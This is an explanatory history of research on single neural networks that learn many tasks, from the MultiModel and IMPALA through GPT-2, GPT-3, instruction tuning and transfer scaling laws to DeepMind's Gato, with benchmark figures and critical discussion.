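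Small sub-networks convert text, images and sound into a common format, and others convert the results back into words or categories. All tasks that involve text share the same converters. Every task also shares the main body of the network, which sits between the converters and does most of the computation. A command at the start of the output, such as "To-English" or "To-Parse-Tree", specifies the task. DeepMind's Gato later extended the idea of one network for many kinds of data to games and robots.

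The MultiModel performed well below the best specialised systems. On ImageNet, the right label was among its five best guesses 86% of the time, compared with 95% for the best system. In translation, it scored 21.2 BLEU on English-to-German and 30.5 on English-to-French, while the best systems scored 26.0 and 40.5. Kaiser and colleagues had spent little time tuning it and expected the gaps to shrink.

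They also trained the same design on single tasks. The table shows the percentage of individual output symbols (words, parts of words or labels) that each version got right.

| Task | Trained alone | Trained on all eight tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 67% | 66% |
| English to German | 71% | 72% |
| Speech | 23% | 41% |
| Parsing | 97% | 98% |

Results on the large tasks hardly changed, but results on speech, which had much less data, improved a great deal. For parsing, the percentage of sentences with a completely correct parse is more informative, since one wrong symbol spoils a parse. It rose from 11.7% with training on parsing alone to 14.5% with training on all eight tasks. This gain is not surprising, because the translation data contained a lot of text. But when Kaiser and colleagues trained only on parsing and ImageNet images, the figure was 12.7%, still higher than for parsing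 alone. They suggested that even tasks this different share some basic computations.

Such transfer between domains with almost nothing in common would be remarkable, but the evidence for it is thin. The usual development set for this parsing data has 1,700 sentences. If Kaiser and colleagues used it, one percentage point is about 17 sentences, which could easily be chance. They did not report how much results varied between runs.

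The training set-up also differed between the joint and single-task runs. In the joint run, each task had its own worker (a process that computes updates), and all the workers changed the same shared weights. A task trained alone had one worker for a similar number of steps, so the shared weights may have received several times as many updates in the joint run. The joint network was also larger. Two of its layers contained a pool of small sub-networks, called experts, and used four at a time. The pool held 240 experts for joint training and 60 for a single task. Some of the gain on parsing and speech may therefore have come from a bigger network or more training rather than from learning the other tasks. Testing this would require training the single-task network with the same 240 experts and the same number of updates.

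One set of weights could handle speech, images and text together, with little loss of performance on the large tasks. This more basic result holds despite the unequal set-up.

### All 57 Atari games

The next attempts on Atari were much larger. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, built a system in which many copies of a network, called actors, play at the same time and send records of their play to a central learner. The learner updates the weights and sends them back. By the time a record arrives, the learner's weights have usually changed, so the record shows how a slightly outdated network played. IMPALA corrects for this by giving each recorded action a weight of

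min(1, π(a|s) / μ(a|s))

where μ(a|s) is the probability that the actor gave to action a on screen s, and π(a|s) is the probability that the learner gives to it now. If the learner would now choose the action half as often, the action counts half as much. With this correction the system could learn from up to 250,000 frames a second, which made it practical to train on many games at once.

Espeholt and colleagues trained one IMPALA network on all 57 Atari games in the standard collection, with 200 million frames of each, and did not tell it which game it was playing. Its median human-normalised score was 59.7% and the mean was 176.9%. Separate IMPALA networks of the same design, one for each game, had a mean of 957.6%. Means on Atari are high because a few games allow enormous scores. Reactor, another system of the time that trained a separate network for each game, had a median of 187%.

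Joint training on Atari clearly lowered performance overall, but the differences on individual games went both ways. The joint network scored 36 on Breakout, while the separate network scored 787. On Frostbite, the game that Lake and colleagues had used to criticise DQN, the joint network scored 2,744 and the separate one only 318. The separate networks also scored zero on Enduro and Freeway, where the joint one did not. The joint network's better scores may not be due to transfer between games, because Espeholt and colleagues adjusted its training settings as it learned, by running 24 copies and favouring the better ones, whereas the separate networks all used one fixed set of settings.

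The result was different on DMLab-30, a set of 30 tasks in a simulated 3D world, including navigating mazes, playing laser tag and following written instructions. With each task's score capped at 100%, the joint network averaged 49.4% and the separate networks 44.5%. Without the extra adjustment of settings, the joint network averaged 46.5%, which is a fairer comparison and a smaller gain. It did much better than the separate networks on language tasks and laser tag, but worse on some others, such as one set on a large fixed map of natural terrain.

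The tasks in DMLab-30 have the same point of view, controls and physics, so a network that learns to move around in one has learned a skill it needs in the others. Most Atari games look different from one another and have different rules. Transfer was better between similar tasks, as it was with Robotank and with the natural and man-made objects in ImageNet.

### Stopping a few games from dominating

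Part of the loss on Atari had a simpler cause, the difference in reward sizes between games. In IMPALA, larger rewards produce larger updates, so a game that gives thousands of points changes the shared weights much more than one that gives ten. Researchers usually clipped every reward to a small fixed range, but a network trained this way learns to collect many rewards regardless of their size. Clipping also does not stop games that give rewards more often from having a larger effect on the weights.

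Hessel and colleagues adapted a method called PopArt to this problem. For each game i, the program keeps a running estimate of the average return μ_i and its spread σ_i, where the return G is the total reward to come. The network then learns from the rescaled return

(G − μ_i) / σ_i

which has about the same size in every game. The differences that this removes are large. Without clipping, the average for Crazy Climber went above 2,500, while for Bowling it never passed 15.

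Rescaling creates a new difficulty, because μ_i and σ_i change as the network gets better at a game. A prediction that was right on the old scale would be wrong on the new one. So whenever the estimates change from μ and σ to μ′ and σ′, PopArt also changes the weights w and the constant b in the layer that predicts returns:

w′ = (σ/σ′) w
b′ = (σb + μ − μ′) / σ′

These changes cancel the effect of the new scale exactly, so the network's predictions in real points stay the same.

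With PopArt, the median over the 57 games rose from 59.7% to 110.7%. Without reward clipping, IMPALA's median was 0.3%, so it learned essentially nothing on at least half the games, while the version with PopArt still had a median above 100%. The gain came from balancing the games, not from the weights PopArt adds by using a separate predictor of returns for each game. When Hessel and colleagues added these predictors without the rescaling, the network did slightly worse than plain IMPALA. During play, the network had no information about which game it was in except the screen and the rewards.

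The median score rose from IMPALA's 59.7% to 110.7% without a larger shared network, which shows that much of the earlier problem was the balance between tasks. Researchers could reasonably have taken IMPALA's score, or the single DQN that learned Boxing but not Pong, as evidence that one network lacked the capacity for so many games. A median of 110.7% still leaves up to half the games below human level, and the best separate networks scored higher.

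AlphaZero, the best-known game-playing program of the period, used a separate network for each game rather than one network for all of them. DeepMind applied the same algorithm to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go, and the program learned each game by playing against itself. Like DQN, AlphaZero was a general algorithm that produced narrow systems. In 2018, training a network for one game was still the better way to get the strongest possible player.

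### The price of a new task

By 2018, a single trained network could do more than one task. There was also fairly good evidence that tasks with little training data benefit from joint training, though the size of the benefit is uncertain because several comparisons gave the joint network an advantage.

None of this work showed that a network could learn a new domain from little data. Hessel and colleagues used 11.4 billion frames, or about six years of continuous play, for just one of the 24 copies they ran to adjust the settings. Their method needed fewer networks than DQN but as much play for each game.

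Of these systems, only Actor-Mimic was substantially tested on tasks missing from its earlier training, and those were all Atari games too. Even there, it learned slowly by human standards. On Breakout, one of its best results, the pre-trained network had reached only 18 points after a million frames, though it eventually scored 311. A million frames is at least four and a half hours of play, more than twice as long as the professional tester practised each game. Kaiser and colleagues wrote that their design would allow new tasks to be added on the fly, but they did not report trying it.

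The forecast about scale was also still unsettled. On DMLab-30, IMPALA's deeper network scored 46.5% and a shallower one 37.1%, which suggests that better networks could gain more from joint training. But two networks are too few to show a trend, and the deeper one had only 1.6 million weights, far fewer than the 60 million in the ImageNet network of 2012. The number of tasks was also limited in practice, because each one needed its own game program with a score or its own collection of labelled examples, and someone had to choose it, prepare it and decide how much it should count in training.

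## 2018 to 2022: language models learn many tasks from general text

In 2018, teaching a network another task usually meant collecting another set of labelled examples. In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (2019), Radford, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI doubted that this would lead to general systems. They agreed with much of what the critics had said, calling the systems of the day "narrow experts" and citing the failures that Lake and colleagues and Jia and Liang had described. They suspected that training on one task in one domain was a major cause of these failures.

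Radford and colleagues started from the fact that a network usually needs hundreds or thousands of examples before it handles new ones well. They argued that if the aim is to handle new tasks, each whole task, with its data and its measure of success, counts as a single example. The two most ambitious multi-task projects in language research had trained on 10 and 17 tasks, but multi-task learning might need hundreds or thousands. Preparing that many by hand would be very hard, so the team looked instead for tasks that people had unintentionally written down in ordinary text on the web.

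### What predicting the next word can teach

A language model is a network that takes in a stretch of text and estimates how likely each possible next token is, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Multiplying these estimates gives the probability of a whole text of n tokens:

p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Training adjusts the weights to make real text as probable as possible. The loss on each token is −log p, where p is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next. Nobody has to label the data, because the text already contains the next token.

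Radford and colleagues found short translations scattered through their training text. In one, someone called Burr complains about the word "perfume" and adds, "It's somewhat better in French: 'parfum.'" If a network gives "parfum" a probability of 1% at that point, its loss on the word is 4.6, using natural logarithms. At 50%, the loss is 0.7. Grammar does little to help predict the word, so the network reduces its loss mainly by learning that "parfum" is French for "perfume". The sentence therefore works as a training example for translation, although it wasn't written to be one.

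Networks can learn other skills in the same way. In the invented sentence "The room was 48 dollars and breakfast was 12, so I paid 60", a network that can add is better at predicting the last number. In "The river that runs through Rome is the Tiber", a network that has stored the fact is better at predicting the last word. A network could also lower its loss by memorising each sentence separately, but that gets harder as the text grows longer and more varied, while a single rule can lower the loss on many sentences.

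Text can also specify the task. Kaiser and colleagues had to build a special command into the MultiModel for each kind of output, but a language model can take the instruction as part of its input. For example, an English sentence followed by an equals sign can tell the model to continue with the French translation.

Radford and colleagues pointed out that training on labelled translations in this form would use the same loss, counted only on the French part. Weights that predicted all the text as well as possible would therefore translate as well as possible, but training might not find such weights in a reasonable time. In preliminary experiments, large enough language models learned several tasks this way, but much more slowly than with labelled training.

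### GPT-2 and T5

Radford and colleagues collected web pages that Reddit users had linked to and other users had rated well, about 8 million documents or 40 gigabytes of text. They used this text to train four transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion weights, and called the largest GPT-2. Then they tested the models on a range of tasks without further training.

GPT-2 was very good at the job it had trained for. It predicted text from other collections better than any earlier system on seven of eight standard tests. On most other tasks it was poor:

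- **Reading comprehension.** GPT-2 had an F1 score of 55 on questions about a document, while people score 89. This matched or beat three of four baseline systems that had trained on more than 127,000 labelled questions. But GPT-2 often seemed to use simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with any name in the document.
- **Translation.** It scored 11.5 BLEU from French to English, where the best method without translated pairs scored 33.5. From English to French it scored 5, slightly worse than replacing each word with its dictionary equivalent.
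- **Summaries.** When the researchers added "TL;DR:", which web users often write before a summary, GPT-2's average score for overlap with human summaries was 21.4. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0.
- **Factual questions.** It answered 4.1% correctly.

Radford and colleagues thought this was far from usable, but some of the results were hard to explain unless prediction had taught the network something about the tasks. They had removed pages in other languages from the training text, leaving only about 10 megabytes of French, roughly a five-hundredth of what translation researchers commonly used. Without "TL;DR:" the summary score fell to 15.0, so those few characters changed what the network did.

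Scores also rose with model size. The LAMBADA test asks for the last word of a passage, which can't be predicted without the earlier sentences. The four models, from smallest to largest, scored 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%. Even the largest had not fully fitted its training text, which left room for larger models to improve.

Later that year, Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues at Google (2019), in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer*, converted every language problem they studied into one with text as input and text as output. Classification, translation and question answering could then share one network design and one loss, which let the team compare many ways of pre-training on dozens of tasks. Their network, T5, set records on many of them. It was a more general base than earlier models, but it still had to be fine-tuned on labelled examples for each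 new task.

### GPT-3 at eight sizes

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tried to remove that need. They wrote that fine-tuning typically took thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples per task, while a person often needs only a brief instruction or a couple of examples. They also worried that a large network fine-tuned on a narrow data set would pick up accidental patterns in it, as Jia and Liang's retrained system had.

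They trained eight models of nearly the same design on 300 billion tokens each, mostly filtered web pages, along with books and Wikipedia. The smallest had 125 million weights and the largest, GPT-3, had 175 billion. They tested each model zero-shot, one-shot (with a single worked example) and few-shot, with as many examples as would fit in the input, typically 10 to 100. (Radford and colleagues had used "zero-shot" for all their tests, although their inputs for translation and factual questions included examples.)

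The table shows results for four of the eight model sizes on three tasks. TriviaQA consists of general knowledge questions, which the models had to answer without looking anything up. The questions in DROP are about a given passage and often require counting or arithmetic. The figures for TriviaQA and LAMBADA are percentages of correct answers, and those for DROP are F1 scores.

| Task | Examples in the input | 125 million weights | 1.3 billion | 13 billion | 175 billion |
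|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0 | 4.2 | 19.7 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA | 1 | 4.2 | 26.5 | 51.3 | 68.0 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 7.0 | 32.1 | 57.5 | 71.2 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 42.7 | 63.6 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA | 1 | 22.0 | 58.3 | 69.0 | 72.5 |
| LAMBADA | 15 | 22.0 | 57.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| DROP | 0 | 9.4 | 16.4 | 24.0 | 23.6 |
| DROP | 1 | 11.7 | 23.0 | 29.2 | 34.3 |
| DROP | 20 | 12.9 | 25.6 | 32.3 | 36.5 |

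With no examples, GPT-3 did better on TriviaQA than the 13-billion-parameter model did with 64, and it also beat a version of T5 fine-tuned on the task, which scored 50.1%. With 64 examples, GPT-3 beat the best fine-tuned system that could look up documents, which scored 68.0%.

On LAMBADA, fifteen examples lowered the smallest model's score by about 20 points but raised the score of GPT-3, the largest, by 10. Brown and colleagues think the examples help by making clear that the answer is exactly one word. A single example lowered every model's score, perhaps because one is too few for the models to recognise the pattern.

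Other researchers had recently noted that doubling the size of the best model improved its score on this same task, LAMBADA, by only 1.5 points, and concluded that ever more hardware and data was not the way forward. GPT-3 beat the previous record by 8 points with no examples and by 18 with fifteen. Size was only part of the reason. With examples, the version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion weights scored 78%, 10 points above the earlier record-holder, which had 17 billion. The earlier scores had been low partly because of how researchers presented the task to the models.

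GPT-3 stayed weak on DROP. Even with 20 examples, it was more than 50 points behind the best fine-tuned system, which scored 89.1, and without examples it did no better than the 13-billion-parameter model. It did even worse on WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 was right 49.4% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and Brown and colleagues could not find a wording of the task that worked well. GPT-3 was generally poor at comparing two sentences. On ANLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, all the smaller models scored about the same as guessing, and only GPT-3 did somewhat better in the hardest round.

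GPT-3 translated much better than GPT-2. Given 64 examples, it scored 39.2 BLEU from French to English and 32.6 from English to French, although 93% of its training text was in English. The MultiModel, which was trained on translated pairs, had scored 30.5 from English to French, though this may not be strictly comparable with GPT-3's score.

Brown and colleagues also made up tasks that were unlikely to appear in the training text in the same form, such as unscrambling words or adding two random numbers. Given examples, GPT-3 reliably added and subtracted two-digit numbers and was usually right with three-digit numbers, a large improvement over the 13-billion-parameter model. It also solved some four- and five-digit problems.

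These results don't show whether the examples in the input let the network learn a new task on the spot or only help it recognise one of the many tasks it met in training. Brown and colleagues chose their terms to avoid taking a side. Some of the test questions might also have been in the training text, and they tried to measure this overlap.

### Instruction tuning

A network that can do a task may still fail if the input does not make the task clear. Instruction tuning is meant to fix this by fine-tuning the network on many tasks at once, each worded as an instruction. For example, a collection of film reviews becomes a set of requests to say whether a review is positive. Researchers then test the network on kinds of task they left out of the fine-tuning.

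Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, made a model called FLAN by fine-tuning a language model of 137 billion weights on more than 60 data sets, with the tasks written as instructions. When neither model was given examples in the input, FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 data sets from kinds of task it had not been fine-tuned on. On six data sets, FLAN without examples clearly beat GPT-3 with examples. One of the six, ANLI, tests how well a model compares sentences, so GPT-3's trouble with this was probably not a fixed limit of models trained on text.

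FLAN and GPT-3 began from different pre-trained models, so the comparison between them is hard to interpret. Comparing FLAN with the same model before instruction tuning is more informative. FLAN did substantially better on the new kinds of task, and its instruction tuning had not included them, so the improvement is a fairly clean case of positive transfer.

It is less clear whether the extra tasks taught FLAN skills that were useful elsewhere or taught it to respond to a request with skills it already had from pre-training. Wei and colleagues found that wording the tasks as natural instructions was important to the result. That favours the second explanation, because wording should matter less if the benefit came only from practising the tasks.

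The T0 project did a similar experiment with a smaller network. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), which introduced T0, turned many labelled data sets into requests, with several wordings for each data set. T0 could also do kinds of tasks it had not trained on. According to *Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023), a survey, it beat models up to 16 times its size on many of the standard tests and up to six times its size on part of BIG-Bench, a more varied collection of tasks. A network therefore did not need to be as large as GPT-3 for zero-shot use, at least on tasks of this sort, if it had suitable training after pre-training.

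Both projects found that more data sets helped. Google's Flan-PaLM was trained on far more tasks, 1,836 in all. The catalogue *Transformer models* (2023) lists versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion weights. The largest scored an average of 9.4 points higher than PaLM, the model it started from, according to the survey *Large Language Models* (2024). But Chung and colleagues, who built Flan-PaLM, found that most of the gain came with the first 282 tasks.

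This levelling off has at least two plausible explanations. The 1,836 tasks came from only 473 data sets, so many of them must have been variations on one another, and the later ones may have added little new. Or, if instruction tuning mainly teaches a network to use what it has already learned, a few hundred tasks may be enough. In either case, the number of tasks alone is a poor measure of how broad the training was.

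### Pre-training measured as extra data

How much task data can general text replace? The transfer law that Hernandez and colleagues fitted to their experiments with English and Python gives a numerical answer for one pair of data types. In their notation it is

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

As before, D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of weights, and D_T is the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much as the pre-training did. D_F and D_T are measured in characters. The other three symbols are constants fitted to the results.

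| Pre-training data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half code in languages other than Python | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

For a network of 40 million weights, pre-trained on text and then trained on 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is 300,000^0.18, or about 9.7, and N^β is 40,000,000^0.38, or about 770. Multiplying these by k gives a D_T of about 140 million characters, roughly 470 times the Python the network had. The direct measurement was closer to 1,000 times. A factor of two is not a large error for a formula that covers a more than ten-thousand-fold range of network sizes, but it does make the formula better for trends than for single predictions.

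Pre-training on the mixture of text and code raises D_T for the same network to about 550 million characters, nearly four times as much. Hernandez and colleagues were surprised that the increase was not larger, since half the mixture was code. For very small amounts of Python, they had expected more than a tenfold gain but found about tenfold. They concluded that it is best to train on the data of interest itself where possible.

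The exponent β was the same for both kinds of pre-training, which suggests that it depends on the network design and the target data rather than on the source. The exponent α was smaller for the mixture, and Hernandez and colleagues propose using it to measure how close the source is to the target, with smaller values meaning closer. For transfer from text to Python, β is about twice α, so making the network 10 times as large increases the transferred data about as much as collecting 100 times as much Python would.

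Most of the apparent transfer must have come from the English itself rather than from any Python already in the "English" text. Before any fine-tuning, the largest networks performed as if they had trained on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. Hernandez and colleagues therefore mixed in another 0.3%. If hidden Python had explained the whole effect, this would have doubled the effective amount of Python, but it rose by a factor of 4.5.

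They also used the law to suggest why a few examples help a model like GPT-3 so much. For a network of that size and a single character of Python, the formula gives the equivalent of about 370 million characters. With 300 characters, about the length of a few short examples, the figure is 2.8 times as high. The estimate is speculative, as they acknowledge, because it extends the law to networks about a hundred times larger than those they measured and to far less data, and it treats examples in the input as fine-tuning data.

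The law does not include the amount of pre-training data, so it cannot show whether still more text would eventually make task data unnecessary. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) adds this quantity. Using a language model with 2.8 billion weights, it fits the loss after fine-tuning to

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where p is the number of tokens in pre-training, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and E is the loss that no amount of training can remove. (α and β are new constants here, unrelated to the earlier ones.) G is called the transfer gap. As p grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero but G stays the same. If the first term is 0.9 and G is 0.1, for example, enough extra pre-training to cut the first term to a tenth reduces the bracket from 1.0 to 0.19. However much text one adds after that, the bracket never falls below 0.1, and only task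 data can reduce the loss further.

Both formulas were fitted to measurements, and the 2024 study notes that another formula might predict the results better. But the transfer gap makes the 2015 dispute more precise. Whether general data can fully replace task data depends on G, which can differ from one pair of data types to another.

### From reusing old tasks to solving new ones

Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its input or recognised ones it had already learned, because nobody could list the tasks in its training text. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) studied this question using tasks simple enough to count.

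Each task is a hidden list of eight numbers, w. To produce an example, a program draws eight random inputs, x, multiplies each by the matching number in w, and adds up the results with a little random noise to get an output, y. A small transformer receives up to 16 pairs of x and y from one task and has to predict each y from its x and the pairs before it. Raventós and colleagues trained the transformer on a fixed set of M tasks, generating fresh examples from them throughout, and then tested it on tasks outside the set.

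There are two good ways to make the predictions, and they give different answers on new tasks. One uses only the training tasks. It estimates w as a weighted average of the M lists it knows, where the weight of list i is proportional to

exp(−Eᵢ / 2σ²)

Eᵢ is the sum of the squared errors that list i makes on the examples so far, and σ² is the variance of the noise, 0.25 in the main experiments. Lists that fit the examples badly get almost no weight. The other way, called ridge regression, ignores the training tasks and works out w from the examples:

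w = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ Xᵀy

Here X is the table of example inputs, y is the list of outputs, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

An example with a single number shows the difference. Suppose the only training tasks were "multiply by 2" and "multiply by 5", and the new examples are 1 → 3 and 2 → 6. A person would infer "multiply by 3" and predict 3 → 9. The first method allows only 2 and 5 as multipliers. Since 2 fits the examples much better, it predicts 6 for 3. Ridge regression estimates the multiplier as (1×3 + 2×6) / (1² + 2² + 0.25), or about 2.86, and predicts 8.6.

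With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer behaved like the first method, excellent on tasks from its training set and poor on new ones. As the number of tasks rose, its predictions moved closer to those of ridge regression, and with enough tasks it solved new ones about as well as is mathematically possible.

Raventós and colleagues then held the number of tasks fixed and gave the network more examples of each. Below about 16,000 tasks, the extra examples generally tied the network more closely to its training tasks, as expected. Above a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks, they instead made the network better at new tasks. Training a smaller network four times as long did not move its threshold, so the result is probably not just an effect of stopping training too early.

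The network needed few tasks compared with the number possible. When each task had 16 or 32 hidden numbers instead of 8, the threshold number of tasks only about doubled or quadrupled, respectively, while the space of possible tasks grew exponentially, so the network could not have succeeded by covering that space. It also beat a version of the first method that blurred the known tasks in the best possible way, so imprecise memory of those tasks cannot fully explain its performance.

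A larger network did not always help. In their smaller transformer, adding layers or widening them raised the threshold, perhaps because a network with more capacity can keep storing separate tasks for longer.

These results help explain why Jia and Liang's retrained reading system learned to handle only one kind of distraction. In Raventós and colleagues' experiments, when there were too few training tasks, adding data without adding tasks made performance on new tasks worse.

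Raventós and colleagues call the new tasks "fundamentally" new, which is too strong for most purposes. Every task was the same kind of sum with different hidden numbers, drawn from the same distribution. The experiment shows that a network can learn a method for a family of tasks from a limited number of its members, but it does not test transfer to another family. It also gives no threshold for language, and the researchers acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide web text into tasks or measure how varied those tasks are.

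### Foundation models and the four claims

By 2021 so much work began from a few pre-trained networks that a group at Stanford University proposed calling them "foundation models". A foundation model is trained on broad data, usually without labels, and people can adapt it to many tasks. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) explains that the name is meant to suggest something central but incomplete. The group thought "large language model" was too narrow because the same approach was spreading to images and other data.

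Fine-tuning a separate copy of a model for each job still produces narrow systems. Brown and colleagues instead tested one fixed copy that followed different instructions, which makes it a general system. In both cases, applications can inherit the model's faults, which the Stanford report describes as a serious risk when so many of them are built on the same model.

By 2020, a single trained system could do many language tasks. GPT-3 answered questions, translated and did simple arithmetic with one set of weights. It beat systems built for specific tasks on TriviaQA and LAMBADA but was far behind them on DROP and WiC, so one network had not yet replaced specialized systems. Tasks also continued to interfere with each other, as Cai and colleagues showed in their 2026 experiments with mathematics and chat.

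The claim that learning does not carry over was also wrong, at least within language and between English and Python. The evidence is better than it was for the MultiModel, because Hernandez and colleagues compared networks of the same size with and without pre-training, and Wei and colleagues tested their model on kinds of task left out of its tuning. These results don't show that learning from text would help a network play a game or move a robot's arm.

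GPT-3 and its seven smaller versions also provided the kind of test the forecast about scale had lacked. They were trained on the same amount of text and differed mainly in size, and on most tasks the larger ones did better and gained more from examples. This was consistent with the computer scientist Richard Sutton's argument, in a 2019 essay, that general methods that use growing computing power win in the end. But scores on DROP improved slowly, and Raventós and colleagues' results suggest that the variety of the text mattered as well as its quantity.

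Deep learning still needed very large data sets, but for pre-training more than for each new task. GPT-3 could pick up some tasks from a few dozen examples, where fine-tuning had needed thousands, but it had first trained on 300 billion tokens. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, would need about 1,700 years to read that much. Marcus had expected networks trained without labels to need as much data as before, and in total they needed much more. But most of it was text that people had already written for other reasons, and one round of pre-training could serve many tasks.

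## 2022 to 2026: one model for games, software and robots

No collection of joint movements and button presses matched the text that GPT-3 had learned from, so someone must produce the data for a network that acts in games, software or the real world. In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) tested whether the method used to train language models works under these conditions. Their network, DeepMind's Gato, uses a single set of 1.2 billion weights to play Atari games, caption photographs, hold simple conversations and stack blocks with a real robot arm.

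### One sequence for words, pictures and joint angles

Like a language model, Gato is a transformer that predicts the next token. To train it on other kinds of data, Reed and colleagues converted everything into a single sequence:

- Text becomes words and pieces of words, numbered from 0 to 31,999.
- Button presses become whole numbers from 0 to 1,023.
- Joint angles, forces and other continuous readings go into 1,024 bins, numbered from 32,000 to 33,023.
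- Images become squares of 16 by 16 pixels, in reading order. A small sub-network turns each square into the kind of list of numbers that the transformer uses for a token.

Sensor readings can differ enormously in size, so a formula first compresses them:

F(x) = sgn(x) × log(100|x| + 1) / log(25,601)

Here sgn(x) is 1 for positive readings and −1 for negative ones. A reading of 10 becomes 0.68 and a reading of 100 becomes 0.91. The range from −1 to 1 is divided into 1,024 equal bins, numbered from 0. The reading of 10 falls in bin 860 and becomes token 32,860. Actions already lie between −1 and 1, so they don't need compressing.

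A recording of play is then a series of moments, each made up of the observation, a separator and the action that the player took. The loss is the same as a language model's, except that some tokens do not count:

L = −Σ m(l) log p(s_l | s₁, …, s_{l−1})

The factor m(l) is 1 if token l belongs to a text or an action, and 0 if it belongs to an observation. In games, Gato is therefore trained to predict the recorded player's actions but not the next screen. When Gato plays a game, a program sends Gato's predicted action to the game, adds the new screen to the sequence, and repeats.

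Many tasks look alike at the start, so Gato usually received part of a successful demonstration as a prompt. But it could process only 1,024 tokens at a time, and a single image can use more than a hundred. In early tests on new environments, prompts with demonstrations made no significant difference. Gato therefore lacked GPT-3's ability to learn new tasks from examples in a prompt.

### 604 tasks

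Most of the recorded players were neural networks. For each Atari game, a specialist network trained for 200 million steps, and Reed and colleagues recorded about 20,000 episodes of its play. They kept only episodes that reached at least 80% of the specialist's best sustained score. The control data totaled 63 million episodes, or about 1.5 trillion tokens. Like Actor-Mimic in 2015, Gato did not reduce the data needed for these tasks, because specialist networks had to learn them first.

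The 604 tasks seem to consist of 596 control tasks and eight collections of text and images. As with Flan-PaLM's 1,836 tasks, the number overstates the variety. The control tasks include 254 levels of one simulated 3D world, 110 tasks from four versions of one set of about 30 physics tasks, and 38 variants of three simulated walking bodies, most with some limbs removed.

On a scale where random play scores 0% and the expert scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. Its averages differed greatly between domains:

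| Domain | Tasks | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (following written instructions on a grid) | 46 | 93.2% |
| DM Lab (simulated 3D world) | 254 | 91.4% |
| Meta-World (simulated robot arm) | 45 | 87.0% |
| DM Control Suite (simulated physics), from sensor readings | 30 | 63.6% |
| DM Control Suite, from images | 28 | 26.3% |
| Atari | 51 | 30.9% |

Gato used the real robot arm to stack blocks of unfamiliar shapes about as reliably as a network trained only for stacking. Its replies in conversation were often superficial or factually wrong.

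Reed and colleagues also trained a network of the same design and size on the 51 Atari games alone. It beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. These games made up only 9.5% of Gato's main training mixture, and a second set of Atari games made up another 10%, so the specialist may have done better because it trained more on Atari. But by the published settings, Gato went through the recordings of the 51 games roughly 40 times, so too little training on them probably doesn't fully explain the gap.

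The other likely cause is that Gato was too small. Reed and colleagues had limited its size so that it could control a robot arm in real time, at 20 actions a second. They compared versions with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights, and the larger ones performed clearly better after the same amount of training. The sceptics had ruled out this trend in their forecast about scale, though three sizes are limited evidence for it.

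### Which earlier training helped on new tasks

Reed and colleagues also tested whether this training makes a new task easier to learn, which is a more demanding test. They left four tasks out of the training data and later fine-tuned the network on each, using between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations.

To find out which data mattered, they compared four copies of the version with 364 million weights. One was pre-trained on all the data, one only on other tasks from the new task's domain, and one only on text and images. The fourth had no pre-training and started from random weights. All four had the same design and received the same demonstrations, so comparing them properly measures transfer. The table compares each kind of pre-training with no pre-training.

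| New task | Same domain only | Text and images only | All data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart (sensor readings) | Helped | No benefit | Helped most |
| Assembling parts with a simulated arm (sensor readings) | Helped | Did harm | Helped most, by a small margin |
| Collecting apples in the right order in a 3D world (images) | Helped, nearly to the maximum score | Helped | No better than same domain |
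| Atari Boxing (images) | No benefit | No benefit | No benefit |

On the pole and robot arm tasks, training on all the data worked better than training only on data from the same domain. Training on text and images alone either didn't help or made results worse, so the gain probably came from other control tasks with sensor readings, such as those with walking bodies. This is evidence of transfer between different simulated worlds, though they all have bodies that move under simulated physics.

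The result on the apple task is more surprising. A network trained only on text and images needed fewer demonstrations to learn to collect apples than an untrained one did. Reed and colleagues suggest that what it had learned from captioned photographs helped because the simulated world looks fairly natural. Describing pictures and moving through a 3D world are very different tasks, so this is evidence of transfer between domains. But training on text and images made no difference once the network had also trained on other levels of the same world.

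In Boxing, the network with random weights seemed to do better than all the pre-trained ones, including the one trained on other Atari games. Reed and colleagues think the game looks too different from the rest of the data. They proposed this explanation after seeing the result, and one game is not enough to tell how common such failures are.

The team also taught the full-size Gato to stack a blue block on a green one with the real robot arm. In all its earlier stacking data, the goal was to put the red block on the blue one, and the block shapes were different too. A person recorded 500 demonstrations of the new task in 2 hours and 45 minutes, and the team added some simulated ones. Gato then succeeded 60% of the time, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded once in 200 attempts.

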